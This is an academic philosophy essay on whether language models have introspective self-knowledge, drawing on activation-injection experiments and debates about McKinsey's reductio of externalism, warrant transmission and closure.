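Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do, and that models can learn to do this without explicit training. The advantage Binder and colleagues found was therefore not just a product of their fine-tuning. But prediction experiments still have to rule out the possibility that the advantage comes from similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts, and they test knowledge of behaviour more than knowledge of present thoughts.

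### Injecting a thought

Lindsey tested present states more directly by changing them. To find a pattern for the concept of bread, he recorded the numbers inside a model (its *activations*) after the request "Tell me about bread". From these he subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents bread. He could then add it to the activations h at one layer while the model was doing something else:

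h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

If an injection simply pushes a model towards the word "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything beforehand, though its report might still be true in Burge's self-verifying way. Asking whether the model notices an unusual thought is important because answering "yes" requires more than producing the injected word, since "love" and "yes" have no special connection.

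At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. It reported the detection before writing the concept's name, so it was not inferring the thought from its own output. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

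If a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm, a "yes" from it is much more informative than a "no". Suppose there is an injection on half the trials. There has certainly been one if the model answers "yes", but a "no" lowers the probability only from 50% to about 44%. (A hundred trials without a false alarm can't show that the false-alarm rate is exactly zero, but it is probably below 3%.) So a model might know some of its states by introspection while being ignorant of most of them.

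Another of Lindsey's experiments separates the internal link from inference more clearly. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it more often said, falsely, that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. The text was the same in each case, so the model's answers must have depended on its earlier internal states as well as on the text.

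### Noticing that something is odd

Anthropic has since replaced the models that Lindsey tested, and other researchers have repeated his experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer.

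Of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 named "apple". If the model had dimly perceived the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, as when someone mistakes a wolf for a dog. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the later layers. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

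This matters a good deal for self-knowledge because self-knowledge concerns what one is thinking. Someone who can tell only that they have something on their mind does not know that they are thinking that water is wet. On this evidence, the link between a network's internal state and its report is better established for the part about whether a thought is present than for the more useful part about what the thought is.

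Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B and found "gate" features in its later layers that normally make it say "no". Many earlier features each respond weakly to a disturbance, and together they can suppress the gates, letting the model say "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting a disturbance and naming the concept are separate abilities.

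The same researchers traced where the ability came from. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a thought on about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when developers trained it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Pairs from any single subject area produced some of the ability, so it does not seem to come from training examples about introspection.

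Post-training may hide the link between a network's internal states and its self-reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, a chatbot's denial that it has inner states is poor evidence about whether it has them.

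The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave models a document about how introspection might work. The document greatly improved detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights but reduced Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### What counts as an internal link

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the experiments so far do not establish introspection in a strong sense. Some earlier researchers asked models to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the input words alone did as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without access to their activations.

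Injection experiments avoid this problem because they change the activations without changing the text. But Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

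This shows that the models did not know where the oddity came from. They may well have been in an odd state in both cases, and they could still have been aware of it, just as people can notice that a tune is stuck in their heads without knowing how it got there.

Singh and colleagues' other, more fundamental objection is that introspection in the strong sense requires a state that *represents* another state, and that a reliable connection is not enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed some threshold might be right every time without representing anything about its own thoughts. A sentiment classifier also uses its internal states, but nobody says it introspects on them.

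If self-knowledge requires such representations, the evidence for it in models is still thin, but not every philosopher thinks they are required. On the account that Singh and colleagues attribute to Alex Byrne, someone who wonders whether she believes that water is wet just considers whether water *is* wet, without needing to inspect her belief. A model could answer the question the same way, and its answer would depend on what it believed. This looks like knowledge gained just by thinking, though the method works for beliefs and not for passing thoughts, such as an idle image of a lake.

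There is also some evidence that the ability extends beyond artificial injections. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report simple internal signals. The parts of the models that responded to artificial changes overlapped moderately with those that reported naturally arising signals. The results do not show whether models have privileged access without such training.

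### Access to a state and knowledge of what it is about

Lindsey's method tests single concepts, such as *water*, but McKinsey's argument concerns whole thoughts, such as the thought that water is wet. This difference would remain even if future models detected and named every injected concept. Lindsey asks whether researchers could extend the method to representations of propositions, and perhaps they could.

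A further difficulty would remain even then. Two networks could start with the same random weights and be trained, one on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, on texts that are identical letter for letter and date from before anyone knew any chemistry. Training would then give them identical weights. A researcher on Earth could extract a pattern for "water", inject it and count the trial as a success when the network wrote "water". Her double on Twin Earth would do the same and get the same results. Yet if externalism is true of networks, the pattern represents H2O in one network and XYZ in the other.

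This difference lies outside the two networks, so no measurement inside them could reveal it. The experiments can show that a report depends on a certain pattern of activity, but what the pattern is about depends partly on where the training text came from. Burge's self-verifying judgments would still be true in both networks because each judgment contains the thought it is about, not because a detector inside the network is reliable.

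Better detection could not make the resulting knowledge a priori in the strict sense, because its warrant would still come from introspection. Anyone who thinks reliability was not enough to give Mr Truetemp's beliefs warrant may doubt that the model would have any warrant at all.

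## Whether the argument against externalism lapses or returns

In the running example, a model with frozen weights and no search tool answers a user's question by writing, "I am thinking that water is wet." Suppose that the answer is true, that it comes from the model's own state, and that the model knows it. Suppose also that externalism is true of the model's thoughts, and let E be the claim that water exists or once existed. McKinsey's argument then applies to the model as it did to Oscar. If the model knows a priori what it is thinking, it can also know E a priori, which is absurd.

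Anyone who believes that everything a network learned is empirical has a quick answer to this.

### Calling the model's self-knowledge empirical

If nothing the model knows is a priori, then its knowledge of what it is thinking isn't either, and the argument's first premise is false. The model can still reason that it is thinking that water is wet, that nobody could think this unless E were true, and that E is therefore true. But it is then inferring an empirical conclusion from an empirical premise, as a doctor does when she infers measles from a rash.

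The model already had plenty of evidence for the conclusion, E, before anyone asked what it was thinking, because its training text includes chemistry lessons, swimming manuals and reports of floods. But this evidence isn't enough to make E harmless, because a belief can have two sources of warrant. Oscar drinks water every day, and it would still be absurd if he could also establish that water exists just by thinking. The evidence in the training text therefore reassures only someone who already denies that the model's self-knowledge is a separate, a priori source of warrant.

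Someone who is sure that thinkers know their own thoughts a priori can use the reductio to refute externalism. That argument lapses for a model with no a priori self-knowledge. But McKinsey keeps externalism and uses the reductio to show that nobody can know a priori that she is having a thought with a wide content. Anyone who says the model's self-knowledge is empirical accepts his conclusion, at least for models.

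Some philosophers would accept it gladly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pierre Jacob, who finds externalism more plausible than anything people believe about introspection, and who thinks that using introspection to test externalism gets things backwards. This attitude is even easier to take towards a model, since there is no long tradition of trusting chatbots about their own thoughts. However, anyone who accepts the argument from origin gives up more than McKinsey asks for, since a model would then lack even the limited a priori access to its thoughts that he allows people.

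### Learning externalism from books

A more modest answer is that the model's self-knowledge may be a priori, but its belief in externalism is not, because it got that belief from philosophers. This answer works against Boghossian's version of the reductio, which requires the thinker to know a priori that if she is thinking that water is wet, then E. A model that took this conditional on trust knows it empirically, if at all, and the same goes for anything the model infers from it.

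Even a model that could work out Putnam's verdicts might not know the conditional by reflection. *Comments on Pryor's "Externalism about Content and McKinsey-Style Reasoning"* (Larkin 2002) sets out a dilemma of James Pryor's. Nobody can know by reflection alone that the people who fixed the reference of "water" picked out a real natural kind. If they had failed, the word might have had some descriptive meaning, in which case one can't know the conditional by reflection. Or it might have had no meaning, in which case one can't know by reflection that one is thinking that water puts out fires.

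Larkin rejects the second half of the dilemma. A small child can know that she is thinking that water puts out fires without being able to wonder whether her thought has a content, because she uses the content rather than talking about it. He thinks the argument fails only because of the conditional. To know that "water" depends on the environment in the way externalists describe, a speaker would have to know what the people who fixed its reference intended. Speakers are rarely among those people, and a language model never is for a word as old as "water".

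McKinsey's own version is unaffected by this, because it relies on a different closure principle. Boghossian's version needs the principle that whoever can know a priori both P and *if P then Q* can know Q a priori. McKinsey's needs the principle that whoever can know P a priori can also know a priori anything P logically implies, whether or not they know that P implies it. McKinsey (2003), in *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority*, complains that most of his critics have attributed the wrong principle to him. On his principle, it doesn't matter whether the model has read or understood Putnam, provided that the implication holds.

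Lasonen-Aarnio (2006) argues in *Externalism and a priori knowledge of the world* that McKinsey's principle makes a priori knowledge of externalism possible after all. In her example, Suzy has a thought about Fred, "That is poisonous", which she could not have if Fred did not exist. If her having the thought logically implies that Fred exists, then the conditional "If Suzy is thinking that that is poisonous, then that exists" is a truth of logic. A truth of logic follows from anything, including 2 + 2 = 4. Suzy knows a priori that 2 + 2 = 4, so by McKinsey's principle she can know the conditional a priori. But the conditional is also about Fred and could not be true unless he existed. She can therefore know a priori that Fred exists, without relying on knowledge of her own thoughts.

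If this is right, calling only the model's self-knowledge empirical does not help. A model that could do a single sum a priori would still have a priori knowledge of the world, and either the closure principle or this kind of externalism would be at fault. McKinsey could answer that the conditional does not follow from arithmetic because, on his view, the conditional could not have been true if Fred had never existed, whereas 2 + 2 would still have been 4. That answer seems fair, although it makes "logically implies" a more delicate notion than the original argument suggested.

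### Three versions that do without "a priori"

Everything so far has depended on the label "a priori", which Williamson thinks marks no deep distinction, but the worry behind the reductio can be stated without it. In *A principled solution to the problem of armchair knowledge*, Martin Davies describes a general problem in which someone has armchair warrants for the premises of an obviously valid argument, although it is implausible that anyone could settle the truth of its conclusion from an armchair. In one of his other examples, the theory that thinking requires a language of thought would seem to let a person learn how her brain is organised without examining it.

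For the model, the worry could take any of these forms:

- *Reflection.* With its weights frozen and nothing new in its input, the model gains knowledge of E by reflecting on what it is thinking.
- *Fresh warrant.* Set aside all the evidence for E in the training text. The model's self-knowledge and externalism together still give it a warrant for E.
- *Peculiar access.* The model has a way of knowing what it is thinking that nobody else has, and so it has a way of finding out E that nobody else has.

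The claim about reflection is not absurd as it stands. People often gain knowledge by going over what they already know. A historian thinking back on two letters she read years ago may realise that they can't both be genuine. Similarly, a model could work out without a search engine that some ancient people must have known how to cross rivers. Freezing the weights keeps out new evidence without removing what the model has already stored. Reflection would be suspicious only if it could establish something that the stored evidence could not.

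This is easier to see when the stored evidence is inconclusive. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet, soon called Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. A few observers reported seeing it, others looked and found nothing, and the question stayed open for decades. Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity explains Mercury's orbit without it. But a model trained only on text written before 1880 might report that it is thinking that Vulcan is hot. If "Vulcan" works as McKinsey thinks most names do, nobody can think this unless Vulcan exists. If the model could know by reflection that it was thinking this, it could settle whether Vulcan exists without astronomical observations.

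That would be absurd, and classifying all the model's knowledge as empirical would not make it any less so. (McKinsey allows that a few names have descriptive meanings, and "Vulcan" may be one of them. For the example, suppose that it isn't.)

The reflection version is therefore worrying only when it becomes the claim about a fresh warrant. Testing that claim means setting aside the evidence about water, much as jurors set aside a confession when a judge tells them to disregard it. They still understand the confession, but they ask what the other evidence supports. Engineers could not do this by removing everything about water from the training text, because the model would lose the concept along with the evidence. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, considers a similar question. He distinguishes six things philosophers might mean by the transmission of warrant. The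 first, which he finds the most immediately plausible, is that an argument and the warrant for its premises together give a thinker what could be her first reason to believe the conclusion.

### Valid arguments that give no new support

Some valid arguments with warranted premises can't provide such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) takes an example from Crispin Wright. Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins. Someone who knows this sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. But the girl's looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only if the observer already has some reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, perhaps that Jocelyn is abroad, so the inference can't supply that reason. It could have supplied one if the observer had instead read Jessica's name in the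 girl's passport.

So whether warrant transmits depends on both the argument and the warrant for its premise. Closure is a separate matter. In the example, the observer has a warrant for believing that the girl isn't Jocelyn, as closure requires, but she didn't get it from the inference. In *Closure and Transmission Again* (2022), Wright still resists attempts to conflate the two.

Davies and Wright think that warrant fails to transmit in McKinsey's case too. Davies points out that if nobody can think that water is wet unless E is true, then nobody can think "I am thinking that water is wet" unless E is true. Someone who seriously doubted E would have to doubt whether she was having any such thought, so she could not use the thought to remove the doubt. Likewise, if the model is unsure whether there is a planet, it should be equally unsure whether its report expresses the thought it seems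 to express.

Wright compares self-knowledge with perception. A person who sees a red wall is normally entitled to assume that it isn't a white wall under red light, even though she hasn't checked. He thinks people are similarly entitled to assume they are not suffering from an *illusion of content*, in which someone seems to be thinking something but has no such thought. A person has this *entitlement* by default and loses it when she has a real reason for doubt. This entitlement is enough for everyday self-knowledge but too weak to prove that water exists.

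As Wright (2003), in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, points out, the explanation that fits the twins applies to beliefs that rest on evidence, and self-knowledge may not be like that. He has therefore proposed a separate test for beliefs that people form directly. Let P be the premise, Q the conclusion and R some rival possibility. The warrant for P does not transmit to Q if:

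- P entails Q;
- the thinker's warrant is a state that she could not tell apart from the one she would be in if R were true;
- R is incompatible with P;
- R would be true if Q were false.

Jessica Brown found a counterexample in which a woman sees a fox in the garbage and infers that the animal isn't a cat. If R is "It isn't a fox", all four conditions hold, because her eyes could be deceiving her, yet seeing a fox is obviously a good reason to believe that the animal isn't a cat. Wright replied by strengthening the third condition so that R must conflict with something a person takes for granted in using the method, such as normal lighting. A cat in the garbage doesn't conflict with anything of that kind, but an empty name does, because a thinker who introspects takes it for granted that there is a thought to find.

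The amended test works well for Vulcan. It is less clear that it works for water, because if there had been no water, people might have used the word "water" for some other liquid. For this reason, Wright later applied the test to the weaker conclusion that some watery substance exists. In *McKinsey one more time* (2011), he says philosophers now widely accept that warrant sometimes fails to transmit, but he counts the McKinsey paradox among the controversial cases. Helen Beebee, in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*, thinks the argument had so little chance of transmitting warrant that it is hard to see what the problem was.

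### Where the warrant for E comes from

If Davies and Wright are right, the inference can't give the model its warrant for E because the model needed one already. Brown and Sarah Sawyer ask where that earlier warrant came from. If the model knows a priori what it is thinking, and this knowledge rests on a warrant for E, then that warrant must be a priori too. This leaves the original absurdity in place, which was that anyone could know E a priori at all, by this inference or otherwise. Sawyer (2015), in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge and the McKinsey Paradox*, adds that defenders of transmission failure accept closure, so they have to say that someone who knows both premises a priori also knows E a priori, though not on the basis of the premises.

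McKinsey uses a simpler example to make much the same point, that transmission can fail while closure of apriority holds. Inferring P from *P and Q* can't give someone a first reason to believe P, since they needed a reason for P before they could accept the conjunction. But they also couldn't know the conjunction a priori without knowing P a priori.

He concedes that transmission failure makes his general closure principle harder to prove, and offers a restricted one. If a thinker knows P a priori, she can also know a consequence Q a priori, provided that her warrant for P either transmits to Q or *strictly depends* on a warrant for Q. It strictly depends on a warrant for Q if she would have no warrant for P without one for Q, and her warrant for Q is not enough by itself to warrant P. If she needs a warrant for Q to know P, and she got that warrant by investigating the world, then her knowledge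 of P rests partly on that investigation and is not a priori. The restricted principle also seems safe from Lasonen-Aarnio's argument, since nobody's warrant for 2 + 2 = 4 depends on, or supports, anything about Fred.

Davies can reply that he takes no position on whether E has an a priori warrant, because transmission fails either way. That is true, but it leaves Brown and Sawyer's question open. Wright answers that the thinker is entitled to assume E without having earned a warrant for it. McKinsey finds this incredible. Oscar has drunk and washed in water every day of his life, so he has as good a warrant for E as anyone could want. If he had never come across water or any evidence of it, it is hard to see what would entitle him to assume that he had. McKinsey also denies that being entitled to rule out an illusion entitles someone to assume whatever would then be true. Someone can be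 entitled to assume without checking that there is no trick lighting, but that does not entitle her to assume without looking that the wall is red.

Brown and Sawyer's question is easy to answer for the pretrained model, whose warrant for E came from the training text. This doesn't help anyone who wants the model's self-knowledge to be wholly a priori, but it addresses the worry about a new warrant. If we set aside the evidence for E in the training text, the model loses its warrant for saying that its thought is about *water*, so it has nothing from which to derive a new warrant for E.

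Sawyer's other objection threatens this answer, because she denies that a thinker needs a warrant for such background conditions. A visitor to the zoo can know by looking that an animal is a zebra only if it isn't a painted mule. But she doesn't first need a warrant for believing that it isn't one, unless she has reason to suspect that it is. In the terms that Melis and Wright used for Norman and his squares, the absence of painted mules is a prop and not a lemma. If E is only a prop for the model, the model's self-knowledge does not rest on the training evidence for E, and Davies and Wright have not explained why that self-knowledge can't produce a fresh warrant.

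Pryor defends a view of this kind about perception. G. E. Moore argued that here is a hand, and therefore there is an external world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pryor thinks that this argument transmits warrant to its conclusion, although it would never persuade a sceptic, who distrusts the premise. A test that doesn't assume which beliefs need a warrant would help us find out whether the model is in the same position as Moore, as Pryor understands him.

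### An example with numbers

Suppose that the model's evidence makes E 90% probable, so P(E) = 0.9. (This is much too low for water, but the number doesn't matter.) Let S be the internal state that leads the model to report a thought about water, and suppose that S is equally likely whether or not E is true, say 0.01 in each case. If the model notices that it is in S, Bayes's theorem gives

P(E | S) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.9.

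The probability of E has not changed. Now let W be the claim "I am thinking about water". If externalism is true, W requires the right environment as well as the right internal state, so we can treat W as S and E together. Before the model notices S, the probability of W is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. Afterwards it is 0.9, the same as the probability of E.

| Claim | Before the model notices S | After it notices S |
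|---|---|---|
| W: "I am thinking about water" | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| E: water exists or once existed | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Noticing S makes W a hundred times more probable but leaves the probability of E unchanged, even though W implies E. The model can't become more confident of E by inferring it from W, because its initial confidence in W already depended on a confidence of 0.9 in E.

The result does not depend on the choice of 0.9. Since W implies E, it can never be more probable than E, so

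P(W | S) ≤ P(E | S) = P(E).

If a belief is justified only when its probability is above some threshold, such as 0.95, then S can justify the model in believing W only if E was already above the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant* describes a similar argument by Roger White about Moore's hand. White's argument is a problem for Pryor because it applies whether or not the thinker had to consider the conclusion first. Several philosophers have replied to White, and a high probability may well not be the same thing as justification.

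Philosophers also disagree about how to define transmission in terms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* compares several proposals. Samir Okasha's covers only cases in which the evidence does not support the premise at all unless one assumes the conclusion. It does not cover the example here, because S raises the probability of W from 0.009 to 0.9 without that assumption. The example fits Jake Chandler's proposal better. He holds that an argument fails to transmit when the evidence raises the premise's probability above the threshold for rational belief but does not raise the conclusion's probability. W and E meet this condition if the threshold is, say, 0.8.

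The assumption most open to question is that S is equally likely whether or not E is true. This is reasonable for Vulcan, since astronomers could have written the same books whether or not the planet existed. It is much less reasonable if E is the claim that a community of people who knew about water once existed, because a network would be very unlikely to develop a pattern of activity for water if nobody had written about it. If S is ten times as likely with such a community as without one, noticing S raises the probability of E from 0.9 to 9/9.1, or about 0.99.

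The model would then have learned something about the world, but only by treating its own state as evidence. An engineer who recorded the activations could draw the same conclusion. She would need to know how networks come to have such patterns, but she would not need externalism. The inference would also not need the step through "I am thinking about water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *indirectness* and illustrates it with another of Wright's examples. A spectator sees a player kick a ball between the posts, concludes that he has scored, and infers that a game of soccer is taking place. If she then noticed that the player was offside, she would no longer believe that he had scored, but she would still believe that a game was taking place, because what she saw was already evidence of one.

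### What an externalist may dispute

The inequality requires only that W implies E and that S is the model's evidence. It therefore doesn't depend on treating W as S and E together, which an externalist may object to. Many externalists deny that a thought about water consists of an inner part and an outer part, but they do believe that W implies E.

It makes sense to give E a probability if E is described in terms of words, for example as the claim that "water" in the training text stood for some real substance. A model could be unsure of that, just as a scholar could be unsure whether an unfamiliar plant name in an old herbal stands for any real plant. Describing E with the concept of water instead would be a problem if the model couldn't have that concept unless E were true, because the model could then consider whether E was true only if it was.

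The serious dispute is about what the model's evidence is. The example assumes that it is S, which would be the same with or without E. Epistemological disjunctivists such as John McDowell reject the corresponding assumption about perception. They say that when someone sees a hand, her evidence is the fact that she sees it, and that a person who hallucinates a hand lacks that evidence even if she can't tell the difference. An externalist can similarly say that the model's evidence is the thought itself rather than S. Its evidence is then W, and P(E | W) = 1, whatever the probability of E was before.

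Wright would answer that a thinker can cite such evidence only if she has an independent reason to rule out the illusion, since the two cases seem the same to her. An externalist can reject this condition, which assumes that people can always tell by reflection what their evidence is. But rejecting it brings the absurdity back. Thirteen years before he proposed Vulcan, Le Verrier predicted Neptune from a disturbance in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers soon found it. Suppose that Neptune had been named before anyone saw it, and that engineers had trained a model on everything written up to that point. The model's thoughts about Neptune would have concerned a real planet. If those thoughts were its evidence, it could have been certain, before astronomers found the planet, that Neptune existed. Nothing in the model's state need have distinguished it from the later model with its thoughts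 about Vulcan.

So an externalist who describes the evidence in this way can't use the calculation to escape McKinsey's reductio, which returns without any mention of the a priori. She might answer that the earlier model would have known, and that we hesitate only because we can't tell its situation from the later model's. Few externalists seem to have wanted to give this answer to McKinsey's argument.

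Sawyer offers a way to avoid the choice. She thinks that knowledge always involves a contrast: a person knows one thing *rather than* another. The visitor to the zoo knows that the animal is a zebra rather than an elephant, but not that it is a zebra rather than a painted mule. Likewise, the model might know that it is thinking that water quenches thirst rather than that coffee does. To reach the troublesome conclusion, it would also have to know that it is thinking about water rather than having a thought whose central concept refers to nothing, which it doesn't know. Sawyer keeps closure, because once the contrasts are explicit, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

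Her account fits Lindsey's injection experiments, in which a correct answer showed at most that the model could tell bread from the other things it might have named. But if self-knowledge provides no more than this, introspection does not establish the full wide content of a thought.

### A way of knowing that others lack

The worry about peculiar access remains, and Byrne pointed out that this is all the reductio threatens. *Privileged* access only means that a person is in a better position than others to know what she is thinking. A man may know better than anyone else how often he interrupts people, because he is always there when he does it. His access is privileged but not peculiar, since a friend who followed him around could find out in the same way.

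This affects which findings about language models are relevant. Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition of introspection tests for privileged access, because it requires a model to do better than an outsider could. A model might pass by making better inferences from its own output than anyone else could, and its success would not revive McKinsey's argument.

Suppose a model does have an internal link to its own states. An engineer with a complete record of its activations and a good theory of what they represent can find out that the model is in S. To find out that it is thinking about water, she also has to investigate the people who wrote the training text and learn what "water" stood for in it. If the model can skip this investigation, it seems to have a private way of knowing a fact about the world.

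On the account that treats S as the evidence, the network can't know W without separate support for E. It has a link to S that the engineer lacks, but its support for E comes from a text that she can read as well. Similarly, a woman with toothache who knows from the calendar that it is Tuesday knows that her tooth is hurting on a Tuesday. Her dentist can look at the same calendar, but he can't know about the pain in the way she does. Although "My tooth is hurting on a Tuesday" implies that it is Tuesday, she can't find out what day it is from her toothache.

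A thinker may therefore know her own thoughts in a way that other people do not, even if her knowledge and theirs both depend on E.

The model can also make one of Burge's self-verifying judgments about its own thought, which the engineer can't do. When she says that the model is thinking that water is wet, she uses her own concept of water, which might differ from the model's. Burge's guarantee holds without any evidence for E, so it provides none. The model trained before 1880 would also use the same concept in thinking that Vulcan was hot and in reporting that thought, even though the planet didn't exist.
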